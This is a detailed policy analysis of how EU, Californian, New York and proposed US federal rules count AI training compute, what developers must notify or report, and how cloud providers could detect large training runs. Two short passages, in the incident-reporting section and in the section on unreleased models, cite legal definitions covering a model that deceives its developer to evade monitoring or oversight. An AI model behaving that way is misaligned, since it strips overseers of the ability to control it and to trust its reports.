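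This can matter a lot for synthetic data. Suppose one trillion of the developer's 13 trillion training tokens were generated for the purpose by an earlier model, also with 100 billion active parameters. The earlier model produced ten trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best tenth. Generation needs only forward passes, so it takes 2 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. In the EU, the developer counts all of this compute, including the compute used for the nine trillion discarded tokens. If the developer publishes the data, the guidelines no longer require it to count any of this compute. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for someone who collected the data from the web, but it is odd for the company that generated it.

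The EU count excludes failed experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something, but it includes rejected samples if the developer needed them to find the good ones. Meta's post-training for Llama 3 included rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and the developer keeps the best, so an EU count for that model would include the compute used to generate the rejected answers. The 3.8 × 10^25 figure above excludes this compute because it covers only pre-training.

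A distilled "student" model might have 20 billion parameters and train on 10 trillion tokens, two trillion of them written by a larger "teacher", Llama 3.1 405B, and kept private. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the teacher's tokens takes 1.6 × 10^24, so the total under the EU guidelines is 2.8 × 10^24. The guidelines exclude the teacher's own training, which would raise the total to 4.1 × 10^25. This exclusion keeps the count manageable, because a student's developer often doesn't know how much compute the teacher's training took. It also makes the student's total a poor guide to where its abilities came from.

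A developer who merges two models by averaging their weights has to add up the compute that went into both, so two separate runs of 6 × 10^24 produce a merged model of 1.2 × 10^25. The guidelines do not cover models that share a base. If the two runs have 5 × 10^24 of pre-training in common, counting it once gives 7 × 10^24, while counting it twice gives 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Counting it once seems right, since the chips did that work only once.

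The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a reward model, which scores attempts in reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether they also exclude the compute used to run it. A developer who is unsure could list the scoring compute separately, so that the regulator can include it or leave it out.

The American texts go further than the EU's only in counting integer operations. On a literal reading of the AI Act, a developer who performed 2 × 10^25 operations, 60% of them on integers, would count only 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations. This is still mostly hypothetical, because developers train large models almost entirely with floating-point numbers.

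Even within the EU, providers must use two counts. They use the broad rule to assess whether a model has systemic risk. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold between ordinary and general-purpose models, they count only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data.

### How accurate the count has to be

The European Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its assumptions and uncertainties. An estimate of 1.18 × 10^25 is therefore acceptable even if the true total could be anywhere from 8.3 × 10^24 to 1.53 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold.

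If a provider's estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24, the model is under the 10^25 threshold even if the true figure is 30% higher than the estimate. If the estimate is above about 1.43 × 10^25, the model is over the threshold even if the true figure is 30% lower. Between those figures, the estimate alone doesn't show which side the model is on. The 30% tolerance applies to the estimate and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A provider whose estimate falls in this range would do better to refine the calculation, for example by including the compute used for attention or replacing an assumed utilisation with a measured one, than to rely on the tolerance.

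One of the Commission's worked examples shows how much the result can depend on the assumed utilisation. An image model is trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips, with a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The Commission rounds the answer to 10^23 FLOP, but the exact product is 1.08 × 10^23, just above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. At 40% utilisation it would be 8.6 × 10^22, just below the threshold.

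SB 53 has no stated margin, so a Californian developer has less guidance on what counts as a reasonable estimate. The 9% that NVIDIA's figure for Llama adds to 6ND for attention could put a training run over the law's 10^26 threshold. A total of 9.5 × 10^25 by 6ND would become 1.04 × 10^26 with the same addition.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that modifies Llama 3.1 405B normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning all of the model's parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.6% of the original compute. Because both runs train the same number of parameters, their compute differs only by the number of tokens, and the company would need more than 5.2 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. The European Commission therefore expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional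 cases.

Applying the rule requires knowing the original model's training compute, which many developers keep secret. If the modifier cannot know or estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not.

A model that Thomson Reuters built on an open model from Alibaba shows the effect this can have. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers never had more than 368 NVIDIA B200 chips and that the final run took three weeks. At a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 25% utilisation, that is at most 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The base model, Qwen3.5-397B, has 17 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure that *ÜberWeb* gives for the earlier Qwen3 models, the original run took 3.7 × 10^24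 FLOP. The modification is then about a tenth of the original, well below a third. But if Thomson Reuters had no basis for estimating the original compute, and the base model did not have systemic risk, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the same modification would use more than eleven times that. A modifier therefore has good reason to make a documented estimate, even a rough one.

There also seems to be a gap just below 10^25. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is only 31% of the original, so by this criterion the second company is not a provider. The guidelines' passage on systemic risk discusses modifiers only where the original model already has systemic risk. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the European Commission could still argue that the modification changed the model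 significantly, or designate the result, but the compute figures alone would not bring the model to its attention.

California has no equivalent rule. Under SB 53, a frontier model's compute includes the original training run and later modifications. A fine-tuner probably becomes a frontier developer only if their own compute reaches 10^26 operations, because the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. No court has had to decide the point, and the rule for counting a model's compute could suggest that anyone who lightly fine-tunes a model of 2 × 10^26 operations has trained a frontier model.

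### The same number with different counting rules

Suppose the EU and California agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but each kept its own counting rule. A developer spends 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 10^24 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data. The EU would count all three, for a total of 1.08 × 10^25, which puts the model above the threshold. California's statute does not name synthetic data generation, so the developer could reasonably argue that the total there is 8.8 × 10^24, below the threshold.

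If negotiators agreed on a threshold figure but let each side decide how to count compute, they would therefore not have a common threshold in practice. For some models, the counting rule matters more than the figure. Including the teacher's training would multiply the distilled student's total by 14, while the EU and Californian thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

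## Notifying regulators: timing and contents of reports

EU law requires developers to notify regulators as soon as they can see that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute, usually before training starts. California requires no notice when a model exceeds 10^26 FLOP. In 2024, the US federal government proposed requiring quarterly reports on large training runs but never put the requirement into effect.

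Suppose a company in San Francisco has an office in New York, customers in the EU and revenue of $2 billion in 2026. On 1 February 2027 it approves a language model that it estimates will take 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train, far more than any of its earlier models. Pre-training starts on 1 March and uses 10^24 FLOP a day for 120 days, and reinforcement learning uses the rest. The table shows what the company must do and by when.

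| Date | Event | What falls due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Company approves the run | EU: the two weeks for notifying the Commission begin |
| 15 February | | EU: last day for the notice |
| 1 March | Pre-training starts | California: the company becomes a large frontier developer and needs a published safety framework. New York: it needs a disclosure statement on file |
| 11 March | Total passes 10^25 | EU: systemic-risk duties apply, with no second notice |
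| 9 June | Total passes 10^26 | California: nothing |
| 1 September | Staff start using the model | California: summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| 15 November | Release | California and New York: transparency report. EU: technical documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary |
| 1 December | Company discovers a critical safety incident | New York: report by 4 December. California: report by 16 December, or disclosure by 2 December if lives are in imminent danger. EU: report any serious incident without undue delay |

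### The EU notice

The European Commission's *Article 52*, which sets out the procedure for models presumed to pose systemic risk, gives the provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known" that it will. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112*, early notice helps the AI Office anticipate which of these models are coming to market.

The phrase "becomes known" is somewhat open to interpretation. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects a provider to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. But the guidelines also refer to crossings that are "reasonably likely", which is a lower standard than knowledge. A company could object that it cancels or shrinks many planned runs, so an approved budget doesn't establish that a particular model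 will pass 10^25. That argument might help a company planning 1.1 × 10^25, but it is weak for one that plans fourteen times the threshold and will reach the threshold in ten days.

A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute, even after release, because the Commission treats anything the same provider later does to the model as part of the model's lifecycle. For example, a developer might plan to use a total of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and then find that its reinforcement learning runs are taking longer than expected. Its two-week notification period would start when it could see that the model was going to pass 10^25 FLOP, which might be well before the model did.

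The notice should give the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures, here 1.4 × 10^26, and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The provider sends it to a dedicated e-mail address at the AI Office, listed in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The guidelines' non-exhaustive list of contents does not include the location of the chips, the planned release date or any safety test.

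### Rebutting the presumption, or failing to notify

A provider that wants to rebut the presumption has to send its arguments with the notice, and they have to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The European Commission looks for benchmark results, either achieved or forecast (for example, by extrapolating from smaller models). It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, training data, expected use of tools and context length (how much text it can handle at once).

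The Commission's FAQ leaves open whether safeguards can justify an exemption. Under the guidelines they cannot, whether planned or already in place, because the Commission regards the underlying risk as still present. A provider can use them only to meet its duty to reduce that risk. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the company in the example has very little chance of an exemption, while a provider that trains at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and expects mediocre benchmark results has a much better chance.

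The timing makes this harder for the provider. The Commission assesses whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", which is usually before training, so the provider has to compare a forecast of its model's performance with existing models. By the time it releases the model, nine months later in the example, better ones may well have appeared. Article 52 lets a provider request reassessment six months after the Commission designates its model, but it gives no such right to a provider that tried to rebut the presumption and failed. There is no obvious reason to give the second provider fewer chances.

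Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision, let the provider respond and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

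If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, including the months before the Commission knew. The Commission can also fine the provider for failing to notify. For the company in the example, the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be about $60 million.

### The quarterly reports proposed in 2024

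The Biden order required the Commerce Department to collect information about large models and computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system and invited public comment (Federal Register, 2024).

Under the proposal, a company would have had to e-mail the Bureau each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The same would have applied to acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. Reports would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. A report due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October.

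The first e-mail only had to identify the activity. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days, on these subjects:

- current and planned training, and how the company protects it from sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they are protected
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour, and what the company did in response
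- anything else that bears on safety, reliability or national security

Companies had to correct incomplete answers within 14 days and answer any further questions within seven. Officials would have learned much more from these answers than the Commission learns from an EU notice.

They might have learned it later, though. The company in the example approved its March run on 1 February, so its first report would have been due on 15 April, two months after the EU notice was due. By then, training had already used about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company had planned the run by mid-January, it would have reported it on 15 January.

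The proposal also differed from the EU rule in what it measured. Its definition of training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the threshold applied to a single "training run". A company that trained one model in two separate runs of 6 × 10^25 could have argued that neither was reportable. For clusters, the Bureau raised the networking requirement from 100 gigabits per second in the order to 300. It also excluded sparsity, a hardware shortcut that skips some zeros and inflates a chip's advertised speed. This removed one uncertainty about peak speed, but the proposal didn't specify a number format.

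The burden on industry would have been small. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each. A company with no more large runs or clusters to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters.

The Bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A proposed rule is not binding, so developers do not have to file these reports. The Bureau had also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. A later administration could probably use that Act to revive the system if Congress keeps the relevant powers in force.

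### California, New York and Illinois

The example company does not have to send California a report when it passes 10^26 operations on 9 June. It already became a large frontier developer on 1 March, when it started the run. The California Legislature included no grace period for new entrants to this class, so the company's safety framework should be ready before training begins. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

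The transparency report is due when the company releases the model or earlier. It has to give:

- the company's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date, languages and types of output
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

A large frontier developer adds summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put this in the system card (the technical document that developers often publish with a model). It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

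California uses training compute to decide who is a frontier developer but does not require anyone to report it. If a company miscounts and concludes that it is below 10^26 operations, it publishes nothing, and the state has no filing that would reveal the mistake.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but this clause's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers.

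New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. This is closer to registration than to notice of a particular training run, because it identifies which companies are active. The details may change, since the final version of the law, signed on 27 March 2026, gives a new office in that department the power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

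According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the New York law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's has no explicit territorial limit. If any of the example company's New York staff help train the model, the company should assume that the New York law covers the model before release.

A company covered by Illinois's SB 315 would benefit from arranging access for its required outside auditor while the model is still in training. The audits may be hard to compare, at least at first. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission warned that outside evaluators were still developing their methods and might apply them inconsistently.

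### Reporting incidents

A frontier developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency. New York allows 72 hours for an ordinary report. A company covered by both laws should therefore follow New York's deadline, unless the 24-hour rule applies.

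California and New York require the same four pieces of information in an incident report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as reportable, a short description in plain language, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer can therefore use the same text for both states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives New York's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, the same as California's.

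The EU and California differ more over what counts as an incident. Suppose thieves copy the example company's model weights and nobody is hurt. The European Commission includes serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents that providers must report, and specifically mentions the theft of a model's parameters. In California, theft of the weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company would therefore have to report the theft to the EU but not to California, unless it met another part of California's definition. One kind of incident in that definition requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

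### Models that the company never releases

In the EU, a company can become a provider without releasing its model. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that decides which European customers get a refund would probably meet this definition, while one that only researchers experiment with normally would not.

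A model that writes much of the code for a company's products is a harder case. The company could argue that the model was useful but not essential, because its engineers could have written the code themselves. A regulator could answer that the products now depend on the model. Only the Court of Justice could settle the question. The example company can't use this argument to avoid the February notice, because it planned to release its model from the start.

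In California, the duties begin with training, so an unreleased model can make its developer a frontier developer. The company does not have to publish a transparency report until it deploys the model, and giving the model to an outside firm mainly for testing or development doesn't count as deployment. But the company must report incidents that occur during internal use. A large frontier developer's framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

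California requires developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. What the state learns depends heavily on how often and how thoroughly developers assess their own models. Large developers in New York can check the reporting section of that state's law for a similar duty.

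The 2024 federal proposal would have covered internal models most simply, because companies would have had to report a training run above 10^26 whether or not they intended to release the resulting model. For governments concerned about what happens inside AI companies, this is an advantage of reporting on training rather than on products.

### What one common report could contain

Regulators could share a form without agreeing on a threshold. A developer would fill it in once and send each regulator the parts it requires, by its deadline. The form would need a public part and a confidential part, since California's transparency reports are public and its incident reports are not. It should also list compute separately for each training stage, so the EU and California could each apply their own counting rule.

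California and New York have already made some provision for shared incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. These provisions cover only federal standards, so a report written for the EU would not qualify unless the law changed.

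Four fields are already common to the EU, California and New York. In the EU they belong to the technical documentation under Annex XI of the AI Act, which the provider keeps ready for the AI Office:

- release date
- types of output
- intended uses
- restrictions on use

California and New York also share these:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- supported languages
- for incidents, the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use

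The remaining fields are not yet common to all three:

- estimated training compute and the method of estimation, which the EU requires
- a breakdown of that compute into pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which none of them requires
- runs planned for the next six months, from the 2024 federal proposal
- the location and speed of the cluster, which the Biden order sought
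- protection of the training process and the model's weights, a subject of the Bureau's proposed questions
- results of tests for dangerous capabilities, which large developers in California publish in summary
- the role of outside evaluators, which California requires large developers to disclose
- risks from internal use, as in California's three-monthly summaries
- achieved or forecast benchmark results, which EU providers submit when they try to rebut the presumption

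## How cloud providers could detect a customer's run crossing a threshold

Every compute figure in these reports comes from the developer. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU nor the US has an independent technical means of checking such a figure. But many developers rent their chips, and a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon Web Services has to record how many chips each customer used, and for how long, for billing. The provider can tell from those records whether a customer could have crossed a threshold, but it is much harder to establish whether the customer did.

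### What a provider sees

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of several to find out what they collect. A provider would need to look at a customer's code or data only for the last row of the table.

| Signal | What it indicates | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved, and how they are networked | Scale and likely use | Yes, to set up the service | Hardly |
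| Hours of use | With the number of chips, a ceiling on compute | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working | Some do | Yes, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines share a job | Some do | Yes, possibly at a substantial cost |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Operations performed | Some do | Yes, probably with slower results |
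| Code, data and model settings | What the job is | No | Not applicable |

Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which can show whether machines elsewhere are taking part in the same job.

A provider doesn't know how many parameters a model has or how many tokens the customer is training it on, so it can't use the 6ND formula. It also doesn't know the purpose of the work, or whether the customer began training the model elsewhere. It may see even less if the customer rents "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which the customer installs all the software. The provider may then be unable to read the chips' own counters, though it still runs the network and can measure power use.

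### The largest run a customer could have done

A provider can calculate the most operations a customer could have performed by multiplying the number of chips rented by the hours rented and each chip's peak speed. Any single training run may have used fewer, because the customer may have left chips idle or divided them among many jobs. To get a more realistic estimate, the provider multiplies this maximum by an assumed utilisation rate. The table shows how many H100s a customer needs to reach each threshold in 90 days.

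| Speed assumed for each chip | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the 16-bit peak | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| Full 16-bit peak | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| Full 8-bit peak | 650 | 6,500 |

The first row is realistic for a well-run training job. In a footnote, Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation, but a calculation from the H100's 16-bit peak gives about 38,000. A provider that set its alert at 60,000 would miss many runs.

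If a provider doesn't know which number format the customer uses, only the last row gives a true upper bound. Relying on upper bounds can cause false alarms, as Llama 3.1 405B shows. Meta trained it on its own chips, but suppose a cloud provider had billed the same 30.84 million H100 hours. At the full 16-bit peak, those hours come to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold of 10^26, although the real total was about 3.8 × 10^25. Assuming 40% utilisation, the provider would have calculated 4.4 × 10^25 and raised no alarm at that threshold. But the same assumption can also miss a run that crosses it, such as one using 30,000 chips at 45% utilisation for 90 days.

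If the provider can read chip activity, it can measure utilisation instead of assuming it. The resulting compute estimate is still an upper bound on the training total, because some of the measured operations may have been unrelated to the model.

Chip counts also go out of date. With Nvidia's newer B200, the first row falls to about 1,430 and 14,300 chips, so a provider is better off setting its alert threshold in operations and converting it to a chip count for each type of chip.

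The revoked US order set its cluster threshold at the equivalent of about 101,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would pass 10^25 FLOP in three days and 10^26 in 29, but a customer could also reach 10^26 in 90 days with only 32,500 chips. A provider that looked only for clusters above the threshold would miss that customer.

Customers usually reserve large clusters ahead of time, so a provider can often do this calculation before training starts. It can also keep a running total. Ansari describes a proposal under which providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the threshold. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million H100 hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come at 3.5 million. The count needs a time limit, because otherwise a company that used 500 chips to answer customers' questions would reach 10^25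 FLOP after 19 months without training anything.

### Telling training from other work

Most large customers who trigger this kind of alarm may well be doing something other than training one large model, such as running many small experiments or serving a finished model to users (inference).

Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of chips with fairly constant activity, regular patterns of traffic between the chips and little traffic to the internet. Inference for the public presumably involves more internet traffic, and activity that rises and falls with demand. Traffic between machines also helps to distinguish one large run from several small ones, since machines working on separate models need to exchange little data.

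People usually cite an accuracy of 95% for such methods, a figure that comes from a classifier trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a record of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Ansari describes it as accuracy in identifying AI training, but according to Heim and colleagues, the task was to tell AI jobs apart across ten model architectures. A good score on that task doesn't establish that a classifier can separate training from inference equally well. Classifiers for other kinds of high-performance computing have had similar accuracy, some of them using only power draw.

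Classifying workloads is likely to be harder on real clusters. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, and nobody was trying to fool them. Ansari found no systematic test of such classifiers against deliberate evasion and no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use.

The EU's rules also create a problem that better classifiers would not solve. They count the compute used to generate attempts for reinforcement learning and to generate private synthetic data, although both use the same forward passes as inference. A provider that excluded everything resembling inference could therefore undercount. In the earlier example, a model takes 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, including 2 × 10^24 for synthetic data. The provider would calculate 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP and place the model below the EU threshold.

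### How many customers each line would flag

The worldwide supply of chips puts a rough ceiling on how many customers could have clusters large enough to cross a threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each were as fast as an H100, they would fill about 6,200 clusters of 3,250 chips, or 620 clusters of 32,500. The number of customers must be far smaller, because the largest companies each use enough chips to fill many clusters. But only about a dozen developers had publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, so flagging customers by chip count alone would probably include many who had trained no such model.

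Suppose a provider has 100 customers with enough chips to reach 10^25 in 90 days, and ten of them are training a model of that size. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would correctly flag nine or ten of those ten and wrongly flag four or five of the other 90, so about a third of its 14 alarms would be false. If only ten customers had enough chips to reach 10^26, and one of them was training a model of that size, the provider would have one or two alarms to examine instead of 14, but the proportion of false alarms would be the same.

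Heim and colleagues therefore propose that classification should be only one step. The provider would first list the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It would verify the identity of any customer who wants that hardware, ask about the intended use, compare the answer with the signals and investigate any mismatch. A mistaken alarm would usually lead to a question to the customer, which is much less harmful than a mistaken report to a regulator.

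### The US proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large models. The US government proposed these duties on 29 January 2024, more than seven months before its separate proposal on developers' quarterly reports.

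The US Department of Commerce's proposed "know your customer" (KYC) rule would have required a cloud provider to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that "results or could result" in a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, under *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the New Rules Regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not have waited for proof. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* points out that the provider would also have had to decide whether the rule covered the customer's model.

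The proposal contained no compute threshold. The Commerce Department was to publish the technical conditions later and update them. In the meantime, Executive Order 14110 set two conditions, which Harned describes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*: the training run had to use more than 10^26 operations, and the cluster had to be in a single data centre, with fast networking and a peak of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer who reached 10^26 operations on 32,500 H100s would have met the first condition but not the second. Harned adds that training distributed across several sites might also have escaped the test.

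The provider would have had 15 days to file a report on:

- the customer's name, address, beneficial owners, means of payment and IP addresses
- the estimated number of operations, and the expected start and end dates
- the main type of chip
- how the customer protects the model's weights, and any serious security breaches in the past four years

In the proposal's worked examples, a run too small to report at the outset would have become reportable if changes during training made the model powerful enough. An American company that invested in a foreign one by giving it cloud credits would also have had to report if it had reason to believe the foreign company would use them for such a model. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have reported to the US provider, which would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

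The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For a 10^26 run that cost $264 million to rent, the maximum would be $528 million.

The scheme did not cover American customers, so the government would have received a report on a Canadian start-up that rented chips in Virginia but not on an American one that rented the same chips for the same purpose. It also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*.

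The proposal appears never to have become law. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a third-party record of the rulemaking, showed no final rule in February 2026. President Trump's revocation of order 14110 removed the legal basis for the training reports. The identity checks rest on an older order, Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which the president still listed among the measures in force under a national emergency he extended in March 2026 (Federal Register). Reviving the identity checks would therefore take less legal work than reviving the training reports.

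The Biden administration tried again in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). The rule also told cloud providers to treat helping certain foreign-headquartered customers train such a model as a warning sign (AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*). The Trump administration rescinded the rule. Later guidance puts the burden on chip sellers, which have to look more closely at a cloud provider when warning signs appear (National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*), although sellers know much less about a particular training run than the provider does.

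### Verifying the total with hardware

Of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari assessed for feasibility, billing records are the most ready for use. He rates them as deployable now, and classifiers as deployable where customers cooperate. A meter on the chip, which would count operations and give regulators a total they could trust, still needs research.

The H100 already has counters that track its operations, memory use and power, but they are meant for finding faults, and someone with access to the chip's firmware could interfere with them. One proposal would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance of operations that runs down with use. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another proposal would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where it would monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This processor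 would be easier to protect than the scattered blocks, but nobody has published measurements of how much it would slow the chip.

Ansari cites estimates that the meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If chip companies started now, the meters would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034, though older chips would still lack them.

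Confidential computing may help sooner. Chips such as the H100 can run code in a sealed area that the cloud provider can't inspect, and can issue a cryptographic statement about what ran there. In principle, a developer could use this to prove its total compute to a regulator without revealing its code or data. Heim and colleagues found that researchers had done less work on proving facts about training than on auditing finished models, and that nobody had fully validated the methods in commercial use.

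People who design treaties seem to put limited trust in cloud providers. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two include customer checks by compute providers and seven include on-site inspectors. This is understandable because a treaty has to work even when a government and its cloud companies cooperate to hide a run.

### Runs outside a single provider's view

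A developer may use several providers for ordinary commercial reasons, and each sees only its own share of the run. Heim and colleagues think splitting a run to avoid detection would be impractical. In their view, a new generation of models needs about ten times the compute of the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below a threshold set just above current models. Their argument is persuasive for a model far above the threshold, but less so for one slightly over it. The run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in the previous section's example could be split between two providers with each share below 10^26. Keeping each share within 10^25 would require at least 14 providers.

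Providers can partly make up for this by recording the speed of a customer's cluster as well as its total compute. A customer who rents 32,500 H100s for 45 days uses half of 10^26 operations, but the same cluster would reach the full amount in 90 days. The provider would then have reason to ask where the rest of the training will take place. To add up their shares of a run, providers would have to exchange information about their customers, which raises problems of commercial secrecy and competition law.

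The larger gap is with developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, because the company that would report a run is also the one that would have to answer for it. Close partnerships, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, have a weaker form of this conflict. Heim and colleagues propose counting internal use in the same way as a customer's, and adding inspections and whistleblower protections.

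Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At that ratio, a cluster for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 33 megawatts, and one for 10^25 FLOP about three. Satellites could therefore find a site built for the higher threshold but might miss one built for the lower, and the images would not show what the chips at either site were computing. Ownership records are also incomplete. Epoch AI could not trace hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, to any owner.

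### Confidentiality, and what a common threshold would change

Customers rent chips on the understanding that the provider won't look at their code or data. Billing and power records reveal less, but a competitor could still use them to learn when a company was training its next model and how large it would be. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers keep the records themselves and report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

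This is harder across borders. EU data-protection law protects individuals more strictly than companies, and the American proposal covered names and IP addresses as well as chip counts. When earlier commenters raised the issue, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that the law either did not protect the information or allowed an exemption. The EU's highest court might disagree, since it has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

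The EU's and California's compute thresholds currently impose duties on developers, and a common threshold would not by itself oblige cloud providers to do anything. If governments did enlist providers to detect large training runs, a provider with data centres in Frankfurt, California and Seoul would benefit from having a single threshold to monitor. Under today's rules, a customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days could train a model above the EU's threshold, but probably not above California's or South Korea's. The provider would need to know where the customer intends to sell the model to tell which rules apply.

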